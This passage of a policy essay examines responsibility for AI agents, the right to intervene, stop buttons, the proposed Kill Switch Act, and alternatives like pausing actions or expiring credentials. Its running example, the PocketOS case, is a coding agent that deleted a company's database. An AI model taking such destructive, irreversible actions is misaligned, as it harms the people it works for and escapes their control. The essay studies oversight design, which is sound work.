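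They describe a case in which everyone behaves reasonably and the condition still fails. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders know they will answer for it but overestimate what the weapon can do. The PocketOS deletion fits this pattern quite well, since Railway presumably knew what its tokens could delete, while Crane, who had to answer to his customers, did not.

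The separability objection looks strong on this account. A firm can satisfy tracing without a stop button by training an executive, telling her what the agent can do, and making clear that she will answer for it. To prevent anything, she must also be able to delay a release or cut a permission. But that is a power over the decision to deploy, while laws like Article 14 give overseers a power over a system already in use.

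Tracking also supports a right to intervene while the agent is running. Suppose the wholesaler's finance director learns that an invoice is forged while the agent is still working through the week's payments. If nothing he learns can change what the agent does, the agent no longer tracks his reasons. A stop function is the crudest way to let a person's change of mind affect what the agent does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't draw this conclusion, and it applies only to agents that run long enough for someone to learn something.

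### Objections to both accounts

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, the opposite of the responsibility gap Matthias describes. If he is right, naming a person and putting their authority in writing is still useful, but for sorting out responsibility among several parties rather than for creating a responsible party. The PocketOS case, which involved a model developer, a coding tool, a cloud host and a founder, seems to fit Kiener's view better than Matthias's.

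Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his argument, but legal liability doesn't require control in the way that moral blame does. Strict liability makes a manufacturer pay for a defect it could not have avoided. A legislature can therefore close the legal gap without giving anyone a right to intervene, though the moral gap would remain. Matthias mentions that society already shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

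Tracing has the opposite problem, because it may require too much. If nobody at a laboratory can foresee what a new model will do, nobody there can understand its possible effects. On a strict reading, the laboratory must not release the model, much as Baum and colleagues would postpone a system that nobody can oversee. Matthias would answer that people will release it anyway. On a milder reading, a provider needs to understand only the kinds of harm that the agent's permissions allow. For example, a provider cannot predict every command a coding agent will issue, but it can foresee that an agent with delete access may delete data.

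### What it costs to keep the right

Critics say a right to intervene makes people feel safer than they are. Without that drawback, a legislature might as well keep the right for cases slow enough for someone to use it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) draws on Melanie Fink's analysis of Article 14 to describe an inverse relationship between reliance on the overseer and the strength of other safeguards.

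If the hypothetical provider described earlier dropped its delay and review of irreversible actions because customers already had a stop button, expected harm would rise by €6 million a year. The button would prevent none of that increase because the AI would act faster than customers could press it.

Reassuring customers can also lead them to use AI agents more. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that the right safeguards "can increase confidence" and make organisations more willing to invest. That is welcome if the safeguards work, but if they don't, customers will give agents more work at the same risk per task, and total harm will grow.

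In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", a standard that every company tries to meet and none tries to exceed, when they might otherwise compete on safety. His example is commercial drones, which years of American approvals held back while China took the market. That example shows regulation slowing an industry, not firms doing the minimum.

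The evidence on his main claim is mixed. Citigroup's London desk operated for years under strict trading rules without copying a better limit from its own New York office, which looks like a firm doing only what the rules required. But the 2025 AI Agent Index found few agents with published safety results, so there is little visible competition on safety for a mandate to destroy. Most of those agents already have a documented stop control, so a law requiring only a stop button would require nothing new of their providers.

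Thierer's objection also applies to compulsory logs and named executives, so it gives no reason to prefer those duties to a right to intervene. Firms may also comply with any of these requirements only for show, as the annual certificates in British banking illustrated. An inspector can detect some of this by comparing a log with a bank's records or timing a halt. It is much harder to check whether the person who can halt the system is paying attention, which only the right to intervene requires.

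Stopping a system can also cause harm. Barlet warns that a shutdown could disrupt overnight any business that depends on the model, and small firms often depend on a single model. Overseers who know this will hesitate to stop a system. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement* therefore recommends interventions that, unlike an emergency stop, let the system resume. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests holding one risky action while the agent continues with tasks that don't depend on it. The Kill Switch Act would have the department consider similar steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version.

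Another option is to give an agent credentials that expire after a limited time. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told IT Brew that he recommends this. If a person has to renew the credentials, the agent stops unless she acts, and she can take as long as she likes to decide. This limits how long an agent can misbehave but not how much it can do before its access expires. PocketOS, for example, would have needed a token that could not delete databases.
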